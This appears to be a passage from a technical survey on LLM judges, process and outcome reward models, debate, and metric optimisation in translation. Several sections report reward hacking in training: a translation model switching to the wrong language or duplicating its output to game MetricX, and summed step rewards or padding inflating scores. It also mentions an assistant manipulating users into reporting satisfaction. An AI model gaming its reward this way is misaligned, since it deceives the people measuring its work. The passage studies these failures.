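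### Long background material

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studied a related case, in which the judge compares answers based on long background material. In a first test of four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, most did well when the background was shorter than 1,000 tokens, but all fell below 50% at 4,000. Results varied much more on a broader set of paired answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for selected judges.

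| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 56.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 64.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after LongRM training | 60.3 | 53.3 | 87.0 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 25% suggests a problem besides poor judgment. Tang and colleagues found that judges with long inputs often didn't follow the required answer format or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation, so some of the low scores reflect unusable answers.

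Their training method first teaches the judge to find the relevant material. To create the training labels, a strong model compares the answers using only the relevant passages, which makes its verdicts more reliable. The researchers then add irrelevant passages until the input reaches the intended length, and keep the original verdict as the label. A second stage trains the judge to give verdicts that match its explanations. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across all lengths rose from 38.4% to 62.1%, but its score on RewardBench, a test with short inputs, fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

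The trained model did much better at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B without this training. Longer background material is unlikely to make a comparison easier, so the longest items were probably easier for other reasons.

### Separating the causes

Most of these studies compare short items with different, longer ones, so other things change along with length.

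| Study | Judges behind the length results | What changes besides input length |
|---|---|---|
| Domhan and Zhu | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet | Number of errors to report, length of a full answer |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Llama and Qwen families, among others | The questions and answers, share of unusable verdicts |
| Wang and colleagues | LLM judges such as Qwen-Plus and GPT-5, and separate reward models | Type and difficulty of task |
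| Fan and colleagues | Models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5 | Share of failed runs, number of steps to check |
| Ameur and colleagues | AER, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks, agents, runs that reached a limit |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 | Topics and difficulty within each dataset |

Only Domhan and Zhu kept the material the same, so harder tasks cannot explain their result. But a longer text also contains more errors, so a complete answer must also be longer. Focus-sentence prompting partly separates the effect of input length from that of answer length. The judge still receives up to about 2,700 tokens but reports on only one sentence, and most of the loss disappears. This suggests that a long input does less harm than having to check and report everything in a single answer. The experiment cannot show whether the judge fails to detect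 the unreported errors or detects them but leaves them out.

Short answers probably don't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Fan and colleagues told their judges to analyse every step and then label it, so the judges weren't free to list only a few errors. Accuracy still fell on the longest runs, perhaps partly because a larger share of them had failed. Reasoning before answering may help, since Gemini 3 Flash lost much less accuracy on long runs with extended reasoning than without it.

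Placing two runs in one prompt roughly doubles what a judge has to read. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why accuracy fell more steeply with input length for their LLM judges than for reward models that scored each run separately. But the judges and reward models were also different models with different training. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give the same model the same runs both separately and in pairs.

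The newer models in the table have not been tested on the same text at several lengths, as in Domhan and Zhu's test, so the results in the table cannot show whether these models still report fewer errors when they check a long text in one pass.

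## Step-level and whole-response reward models

The appeal of process reward models (PRMs) over outcome reward models (ORMs) is that they judge each step separately, so they never have to report every fault of a long output in a single answer. Researchers have compared the two mostly on mathematics, which is unusually well suited to scoring steps.

### How developers train each kind

To train an ORM for mathematics, developers have a language model write many solutions to each problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one and labels the whole solution y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it isn't. If r is the ORM's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, training minimises

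loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a wrong answer, an estimate of 0.9 costs 2.3, while an estimate of 0.6 costs only 0.9.

A PRM needs a label for every step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had annotators read a model's solution beside a reference solution and mark the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

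Such labels are expensive, so many developers now estimate them by sampling. A language model completes the solution from a given step, say 16 times, and the step's label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. The labels are noisy. If the true chance of reaching the right answer is 50%, about one label in five will be below 35% or above 65%. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a PRM to also estimate how reliable each of its scores is. When the PRM chose among 16 solutions to problems with images, discounting unreliable scores raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard PRM, depending on the base model.

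An ORM can produce step scores too. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. *AutoPSV* (2024) includes a theorem that if a model trained this way fits its data perfectly, it estimates the chance of a right answer given the steps so far. Many solutions share an opening but end differently, so the best single prediction for that opening is the fraction that reach the right answer.

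### Two meanings of a step score

A step score may therefore stand for either of two probabilities:

v = P(this step is valid, given the steps before it)

q = P(the final answer will be right, given the steps so far)

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes to get 1/4. The step is invalid, so v is close to 0, but the answer is right, so q is close to 1. Another pupil starts by writing 16/64 = 10/64 + 6/64. This is true, so v is 1, but the pupil now has two fractions to reduce and add. If only 10 of 16 continuations from this step reach 1/4, the estimate of q is 0.63.

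Uesato and colleagues report a model's solution to a word problem that asks how many face masks a character uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

Labelling rules differ. Under the rules of *VersaPRM* (2025), a correct step can count as good even if it leads in the wrong direction, as long as it was reasonable to try. That is close to v, whereas Li and colleagues define their step score as q. Uesato and colleagues' annotators used a mixed rule, under which a major mistake was either a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the solution.

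Sampled labels always measure q, and they also depend on which model writes the continuations. A stronger model may notice a mistake and repair it, so the same wrong step can get a higher label. For agents, these labels often have no obvious alternative. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome.

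### From step scores to one number

Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of solution A at 0.99, 0.99, 0.45 and 0.99, and each of the four steps of solution B at 0.84.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.855 | 0.840 | A |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.50 | B |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.84 | B |
| Last step | 0.99 | 0.84 | A |

The right ranking depends on what the scores mean. If they estimate v, the chance that a step is valid given that the steps before it are valid, then solution A probably contains an invalid step. Multiplying the scores is then the natural rule, because the product is the chance that the whole derivation is valid. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines a solution's score this way.

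If the scores estimate q, the outcome of solution A was still uncertain after the third step and became clear after the fourth. The last score is the estimate for the finished solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty several times. A solution whose chance of success stays at 50% through four steps would get a product of 0.06.

The product also falls as a solution gets longer. If solution B had taken six steps at 0.84 each, its product would be 0.35 and it would rank below A, even though its mean, minimum and last score would not change. The mean does not correspond to any probability under either meaning, but it is commonly used, and Li and colleagues compare their own method against it as the standard.

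### Why step scores suit mathematics

A derivation is valid if every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and it solves the problem if the last step also answers the question asked. A judge can check all of this one step at a time without looking ahead, because later steps can't make a valid step invalid. Step scores are therefore a good reason to reject a derivation if any is low and to accept it if all are high.

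A report meets few of these conditions. Its paragraphs mostly do not follow from one another, so a judge has to check them against outside sources. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on PRMs has concentrated on formal reasoning, and that a system that retrieves documents needs its evidence checked as well as its logic. A report on a merger can also leave out the risks even if every paragraph is sound. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) handles omissions in doctors' notes with a separate completeness score for each medical problem. In one example, the plan for a patient with neck strain leaves out an MRI scan and receives a completeness score of 0.11.

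In a codebase, a later edit can make a correct step wrong. For example, an agent writes a function that returns prices in euros, and twenty edits later it changes the rest of the program to work in cents. The function was right when the judge scored it, so it keeps its high score even though the program now charges customers the wrong amounts. A judge could give the later edit a low score instead, but only if it checked that edit against every function it affects.

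Office tasks also have limits on totals, such as a budget for supplies, and permissions that may not appear in the trajectory. Their steps can also be useful without being right. Uesato and colleagues point out that in mathematics, a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely, so training on answers also tends to improve the steps. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

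Biology protocols are an intermediate case because each step depends on materials that earlier steps prepared. *BioPRM* (2026) scores every step of a protocol and gives the whole protocol a separate verdict.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison of supervising solution steps and supervising only final answers, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter language model to imitate complete human solutions, which supervises the steps. They gave another version only five worked examples, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. At test time, each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

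The study measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Annotators estimated trace error from 200 correct-answer solutions per model.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
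| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right-answer solutions | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two training methods produce almost equally good answers, but training on answers alone produces much worse steps. Judging only the answers would have missed most of this difference.

The ORM did nearly as well as the PRM on both measures, which is harder to explain. Its predictions agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer, though they warn that this may be specific to mathematics. The experiment was also a weak test of the difference between the two reward models. The PRM started from the trained ORM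 and was then trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, and the gap between the trace errors of 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the disagreement between raters.

About six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human step labels. They focused much of the labelling on solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because these expose the PRM's mistakes. When each reward model selected one of 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM's choice was correct for 78% of a representative set of test problems and the ORM's for 72%. The two had different training data, but the PRM also did better in smaller experiments with matched data. Harder problems and many more labels may explain why step labels made a clearer difference here than on GSM8K.

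Later developers replaced most of the human labels with sampled ones. Some also had the PRM analyze each step in writing before judging it. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs are often better than ORMs at choosing among solutions to multi-step problems, but that their advantage is less clear when they supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

### What a theorem on step labels covers

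Step labels may not be worth their cost if final answers contain nearly as much information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a version of this condition in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. In their model, a trajectory has H steps. Each step earns a true reward that depends only on the current state and action, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner sees every step's reward under process supervision but only the sum under outcome supervision.

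The learner takes n trajectories that some existing policy has already produced and chooses, from M candidate reward functions that include the true one, the function whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated value of any new policy differs from its true value by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

C measures how well the data cover the new policy. For each state and action, compare how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action with how often the old policy did; C is the largest of these ratios. Methods that use step labels also depend on C, so having only totals makes learning harder by no more than a power of H.

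This result is surprising because an overestimate for one step can cancel an underestimate for another. The proof relies on trajectories that pass through the same state. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out of it. If the learner overestimates only one route in, no error on the routes out can correct the totals for both routes in, so some total will be wrong. The only errors that can remain are matching ones, such as overestimating both routes in and underestimating both routes out by the same amount. These are harmless because they leave every total unchanged.

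In generated text, however, different trajectories rarely reach the same state. If the state is the whole text so far, two texts that differ in their first sentence never share a state again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that covering the states then means covering entire trajectories, which can be exponentially harder. A shorter state would improve coverage, but if it omits the name first given to the bicycle-hire card, a reward based on that state cannot favor text that repeats the name.

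The theorem also compares two ways of revealing the same reward, so it doesn't apply to labels that record different things. If the outcome label for the newspaper's agent is 1 whenever the article is online, the label doesn't reflect the agent's misuse of the password, and collecting more trajectories won't change that. A human who labels the steps for permission adds the missing information. Similarly, if a missing caveat lowers neither a step's reward nor the outcome, both kinds of supervision will miss it.

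In the same paper, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that rewarding each step by the change in q, known as the advantage, preserves the best policy, whereas rewarding q itself can lead to a policy that falls short of the best by a third of the maximum reward. Suppose two solutions each start with a 0.5 chance of success. After each of three steps, the chance is 0.9, 0.9 and 0 in the first solution, and 0.3, 0.4 and 1 in the second. Adding up q gives 1.8 and 1.7, which favours the first solution even though it ends in a wrong answer. Adding up the changes in q gives −0.5 and +0.5, which favours the correct solution.

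Their main theorem covers only existing data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect their own data. They found that outcome labels still suffice in many settings, but they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of trials needed with outcome labels grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward. With step rewards, it grows only with the square of that number.

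### Learning to find the wrong step from final answers

Least squares treats the outcome as a sum of contributions from every step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, instead start from the rule that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong, which fits derivations better. At each step, their PRM estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Training combines these estimates into a single probability and compares it with the final-answer label.

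Taking the maximum, the obvious way to combine them, failed because the last opening is the complete solution. The model could satisfy the training objective by predicting the outcome there and giving meaningless values everywhere else, and so it turned into an ORM.

The researchers replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which a higher p gets a larger weight, proportional to e^(p/α). The result is close to the maximum when α is very small and close to the mean when α is very large. For example, with α set to 1 and a wrong four-step solution whose error is in step three, a model that flags only the last step (0, 0, 0, 0.9) gets a combined value of 0.41. A model that flags steps three and four (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) gets 0.65, and so a smaller loss. Flagging every step of a wrong solution would raise the combined value further, but many of the same correct opening steps also occur in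 solutions that end correctly, where flagging them increases the loss.

They tested the model on ProcessBench, where the task is to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model, the new method scored 40.2. A model trained on the same solutions with labels from sampled continuations scored 27.8, which suggests that estimates of q are poor labels for training a model to locate invalid steps. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 56.5 for a model of the same family and size trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels.

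Part of the remaining gap arises because final answers are sometimes right by luck. Jia, Fang and colleagues also tested labels for whole solutions that were derived from human step labels and recorded whether a solution contained an error anywhere. With these labels and a suitable α, the method almost matched a PRM trained on every step label. An accurate label for the whole solution can therefore replace much of the step labelling for finding errors in a derivation, and a check of the final answer is a poorer substitute.

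The weakest-link rule assumes that a partial response containing an error can never become correct. That is reasonable for a derivation without self-correction, but not for omissions in a report. Every draft of the merger report lacks the risk section until somebody writes it, so the omission is an error only if the finished report still lacks that section.

### What later steps reveal

Most PRMs judge a step using only the problem and the steps before it, which is necessary for guiding a solution while a model is still writing it. They can detect that a total exceeds a budget, that a figure contradicts an earlier one, or that a card is being called by a second name. They cannot determine whether the agent will return a borrowed file, whether the report will cover the risks, or whether an odd step will prove useful. For example, a solver may write "try x = 3" without justification and then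 show by substitution that 3 solves the equation.

Zhang and colleagues built a judge, the Global Perspective PRM, that assesses each step using the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and all the later steps. It checks whether the step is valid, serves the question and agrees with the earlier steps, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time from a version with 4 billion parameters.

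| What the judge received | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| No later steps | 71.6 | 56.3 |
| No earlier verdicts | 69.8 | 61.1 |
| Neither | 66.2 | 57.0 |

On ProcessBench, the judge scored 16 points lower without the later steps. Its earlier verdicts helped there only alongside the later steps, and with the verdicts alone it did no better than with neither. The later steps made little difference on PRMBench, which covers nine categories of step-level judgment. Removing the check on whether a step serves the question lowered the ProcessBench score by 3.0 points and the PRMBench score by 7.6.

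The later steps can show that an apparent detour was sound, or reveal that the solution ends badly. Both help the judge, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The training data encourage the judge to treat a bad ending as evidence about earlier steps. Lightman and colleagues' labelled solutions stop at the first error, so for the final stage of training Zhang and colleagues had a model write the rest and kept only continuations with a wrong answer. A judge trained on these may partly infer v from q.

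Giving the judge the wider view uses about 10% more tokens per problem when the solution already exists. During a search it uses 72% more, because a model has to complete each candidate step before the judge can score it, but the accuracy of the solutions found rose from 48.6% to 55.0%.

A version with 14 billion parameters also located the earliest error in 54.0% of failed agent runs, without any training on agents, compared with 45.0% for a debugging method built on GPT-4.1 and 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. But size and general ability still matter a lot. On ProcessBench, this version scored 75.8, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 with only a prompt. The judge also gives only one verdict per step, even though its input includes the whole trajectory, so it has no way to record that a section is missing.

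### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All of these methods assume that a good enough judge can find the step that makes a long argument wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found a problem with this assumption while testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Their tests used people as the debaters. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks the weakest, and they repeat this with the chosen claim until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The opponent knew that the conclusion was false but could not say which step to attack. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

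Suppose one step of a 100-step argument is flawed, but a reviewer can't tell which one and rates every step 99% likely to be valid. The mean and minimum of the step scores are both 0.99. The product of the scores is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, which reflects some doubt, but a sound argument of the same length and difficulty would get the same result. Letting the opponent object that there must be an error somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest opponent could make that objection to any long argument.

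*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. A prover breaks the claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each a probability instead of picking out the false one. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. An estimator that gives the conclusion a low probability but can't locate the flaw can slightly lower its probability for each of the 100 steps. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

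"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that true claims have stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps do not change the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be correct, is not stable. Raising each step to 99.9% raises the probability that the whole chain is correct from 0.37 to 0.90, and few reviewers can tell 99% confidence from 99.9%. A program that checks every step exactly would solve this problem, as it does for formal proofs, but a research report or a business plan rarely consists of steps that a program can check.

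## What happens when a segment score is optimised

A score that misses a fault does limited harm if people only use it to report results. But developers also use scores to choose among outputs and to train models. Doing so can make the missed fault more or less common, or have no effect on it, depending on how the fault is related to the score.

### How an unseen failure responds

Suppose the score and the severity of some failure are jointly normally distributed with correlation ρ. If σ is the standard deviation of the severity, keeping the highest-scoring of N outputs changes its average by

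ρ × σ × m

where m is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two outputs, 1.42 for eight and 2.07 for 32.

If the failure is unrelated to the score, ρ is zero and selection leaves the failure as common as before, however many outputs the model writes. Training on such a score does not reward the model for avoiding the failure. For example, a translation system may learn to write better sentences and still change a product's name from one sentence to the next.

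If the failure becomes rarer as the score rises, optimising the score also reduces the failure, even though nobody measures it. This could happen with names if the abilities that help a system translate sentences accurately also help it translate names consistently across a text.

Optimisation does active harm only if the failure becomes more common as the score rises. Suppose a report on a merger has eight paragraphs on benefits, which score 90 each, and two on risks, which score 75 each because the evidence for them is thinner. The mean is 87. Without the two risk paragraphs it would be 90, so a program that selects the report with the highest mean would pick the incomplete one, and training on the mean would reward a model for leaving the risks out.

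A correlation measured on ordinary outputs may also no longer hold after training. Training moves a model towards outputs that were rare or absent when researchers checked the metric, and the metric may score those very inaccurately.

### Choosing each segment separately

Suppose two translations of a ten-segment document are equally good. One uses "City Cycle Card" throughout and the other uses "Urban Bike Pass". A metric gives every segment the same underlying score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, and a program takes the higher-scoring version of each segment. Each choice is effectively a coin toss, so the probability that all ten segments come from the same translation is

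2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512

The mean score still rises. On average, the higher of two such scores exceeds the underlying score by s/√π, or about 0.56s. If the underlying score is 90 and s is 5, the chosen segments average about 92.8. That gain is only noise, because no segment is better than the one it replaced. The finished document switches names 4.5 times on average.

The program could instead compare the mean scores of the two complete translations and keep all of the one with the higher mean. The names would then stay consistent, but the score would rise less, because averaging over ten segments cancels much of the noise.

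| Method | Candidates | Rise in mean score | Chance of a consistent document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose each segment | 2 | 0.56s | 1 in 512 |
| Choose each segment | 8 | 1.42s | 1 in 134 million |
| Choose a whole document | 2 | 0.18s | certain |
| Choose a whole document | 8 | 0.45s | certain |

A developer who compared these methods by mean segment score would pick the one that damages the document. That method produces the kind of mixed document that Kim and colleagues assembled on purpose. Their annotators did not score those documents lower, so an ESA evaluation might not reveal the damage either.

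Mixing often happens even when one translation is clearly better. If that translation has a 90% chance of winning each of ten segments independently, its chance of winning all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. But mixing does no harm if the candidates already use the same names and style. A program can also take its earlier choices into account, in which case the two-style argument that separate scores cannot reward consistency no longer applies.

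### Evidence from reranking

Reranking means choosing among finished translations. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) gives the usual formula for reranking by quality estimation, which picks the highest-scoring candidate for each source sentence, regardless of which candidates are picked for the other sentences.

*Better Document-Level Machine Translation with Bayes' Rule* (Yu, Sartran and colleagues, 2019) compared choosing each sentence's translation separately with choosing it in light of the sentences already translated. For each sentence in a set of Chinese documents, a translation system proposed 50 English versions. Two rerankers then scored these partly by how well the Chinese could be recovered from the English and partly by how probable the English was under a language model. In the sentence reranker, the language model scored each sentence on its own. In the document reranker, it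 scored each sentence given the English sentences chosen so far, and the program kept the five best partial documents at each step.

The two methods scored almost the same on BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with human reference translations. On the validation set, the sentence reranker scored 51.33 and the document reranker 51.99. Four native English speakers then compared the two outputs for 50 documents on which the methods differed substantially. By majority vote, the document reranker was better in 25, worse in 13 and tied in 12. Yu and colleagues report this result as significant in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence is moderate.

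Their examples include a list in which each item begins with "continue". The sentence reranker started one item with "we should continue", which is a good translation by itself but breaks the pattern. The researchers give similar examples for tense, number and word choice. They did not count inconsistencies, so the human preference could partly reflect other improvements.

More recent work has reranked complete translations. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) generated up to 32 translations of each text between English and Japanese and kept the one with the highest quality-estimation score. With the best quality-estimation metric, this raised BLEURT, a learned metric that uses a reference translation, by 5.09 points. The gain was 2.34 points on the longest documents.

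Scoring a text in one pass worked better than averaging sentence scores. For the translation model ALMA-7B, BLEURT rose from 47.77 to 52.48 with whole-text scores and to 51.48 with averaged sentence scores. But translators often merge or split sentences, so the averaging method sometimes compared a sentence with the wrong part of the source. The difference between the two methods was smallest for a system that kept sentences aligned, which suggests misalignment explains some of the difference.

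Both methods in this experiment selected complete translations, so neither could combine sentences from different candidates. The experiment therefore can't show how much consistency would be lost by selecting each sentence separately. The texts also averaged only 4.3 sentences, and Mrozinski and colleagues did not measure consistency or ask people to judge the results. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports lower scores when paragraphs were split into sentences, translated separately and rejoined, but splitting also gave the translation system less context.

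Some leading systems still choose or combine translations in small pieces. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote eight translations, with each attempt intended to improve on the last. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared candidates in pairs, and the number of wins decided the final choice. The paper mostly describes the unit of translation as a source segment, but in one place refers to translating each document eight times. If the system chooses a translation for each segment separately, one paragraph may come from GPT-5.4 and the next from Gemini.

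Wu and colleagues also tested how well judges and metrics ranked eight translations of the same paragraph from WMT25. The best of the older metrics had a Kendall's tau of only 0.05 with human scores for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, which is close to the random differences assumed in the ten-segment example. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.22 and 0.31. Noise in the human scores also limits how high these figures could be. The researchers did not measure consistency between segments.

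The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), by a team at Tencent, describes a related method in which a second model merges six translations of a segment into one. This could reduce differences within the segment, but the model can't match its translation to neighbouring segments because the prompt doesn't include them.

Translating a document in chunks can cause the same problem as selecting its translation segment by segment. In *Index-Translate*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) show passages where their model kept recurring names, such as Zeitlin, consistent when it translated a long document in one go, but changed them when it worked in chunks, even with a glossary. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

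### Reward hacking in translation training

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection and changes the model each time. A model hacks its reward when it learns to score well without doing the task well.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model called LLaMAX on single sentences without reference translations. With the MetricX score as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from under 8% to over 92%. MetricX could not reliably detect which language the prompt had requested. A smaller model learned to write every translation twice, apparently because MetricX treated the second copy as a human reference.

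The researchers then gave outputs in the wrong language the lowest possible reward. Finally, they added a reward for matching the words of the source, to discourage omissions and additions. In the results table, the quality columns cover translation out of seven test languages, and xCOMET gives the minimum score to outputs in the wrong language. Reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | xCOMET | spBLEU |
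|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83 | 65.73 | 15.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 0.01 | 1.47 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 70.84 | 12.38 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.44% | 65 | 70.25 | 18.11 |

With the language check alone, xCOMET rose while spBLEU, a version of BLEU for many languages, fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to added content. Length alone doesn't explain it, because the translations were slightly shorter than before training. Adding word matching raised spBLEU well above its starting point and lowered xCOMET only slightly. People compared the final system with the original in two language pairs. They preferred the final system in 42% and 51% of cases and called 34% and 39% ties. They did not assess the version with the language check alone, on which the two metrics disagreed.

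Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split in *Translation with Thought* when they rewarded a model only with COMET-type scores. The scores stayed high while BLEU dropped quickly, and the model produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. A fall in BLEU alone doesn't show that translations got worse, since a good paraphrase also shares fewer words with the reference, but copying source words is clearly a fault. Adding BLEU to the reward stopped the divergence, but BLEU was then no longer an independent check on the training.

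Choosing outputs by a metric can expose the metric's flaws even without training. In one test by Mrozinski and colleagues, a language model listed a translation's errors and a program added up the penalties. Using this score to choose between two ALMA-7B candidates gave an average COMET score of 72.88, slightly above the 72.62 without selection. With 32 candidates, the average fell to 71.30. The researchers point out that a nonsensical translation may receive just one major error, while a flawed but understandable one has more errors to list. Human MQM annotators avoid this by giving a garbled segment the maximum penalty.

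A reader could find nearly all these faults by comparing one sentence with its source. The experiments therefore show that optimisation can amplify errors a metric overlooks, but not that it makes names or style less consistent across a document. Liu and colleagues trained on single sentences, which gives a model no opportunity to learn consistency between sentences.

Rewards based on whole documents give some idea of what happens to a quality that isn't rewarded. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on documents with XML markup, which labels headings, lists and other parts. When the reward measured how closely the document's structure matched the reference, the structure score rose from 97.86 to 98.19, and a score that combined structure and wording rose from 62.67 to 63.24. Rewarding the combined score raised it further, to 64.41, but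 the structure score fell to 97.70. A reward that checked only whether the markup was valid made both translation and structure worse.

Developers can also reward consistency directly. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward in which a language model scores the consistency of terms, style and context across the text, as well as accuracy, readability and cultural fit. This can reward the model being trained for keeping a name consistent, provided the scoring model is given enough of the text to detect a change.

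### Adding up step rewards or taking the lowest

The rule for combining a PRM's step rewards can itself encourage reward hacking. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, usually discounting later ones. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training in which a model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six steps of a partly wrong solution. The thinking steps earned 2.71 in total and the solution steps earned −0.17, so the model could have earned 2.71 instead of 2.54 by stopping before it tried to solve the problem.

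Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's reward as credit, and later steps receive none. They approximate this by multiplying each reward r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest reward when T is small. In the same example, this rule gives every step negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step. The minimum also keeps the total within the range of a single reward, however many steps the model writes.

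The tests of both rules used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels. The training set contained about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on five competition-level benchmarks. Except for the summed run, each result comes from the model's best saved version.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% |
| Step rewards, sum | about 30% after 80 updates |
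| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step rewards, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step rewards, minimum, with final answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Training with the sum of the PRM's scores collapsed after only 25 updates, even with final-answer rewards added for a tenth of the problems. Training with the minimum of the scores matched the accuracy of training with final answers alone on one of the benchmarks, in about 30% as many updates. Both runs used the same PRM, so the aggregation rule is the likely cause of the collapse.

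The combined reward's lead is less secure than the average suggests, because nearly all of the lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averaged 46.0%, against 45.4% for the minimum alone. However, the combined reward also came first on two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

### Padding and missing steps

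Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the model adds seven correct but useless steps that score 0.95 each.

| Rule | Original solution | With seven extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.00 | 8.65 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The extra steps more than quadruple the sum and make the mean look acceptable, even though the serious error remains. A sum is safer if each step's score is only the change it makes to the chance of success, because a useless step then adds nothing.

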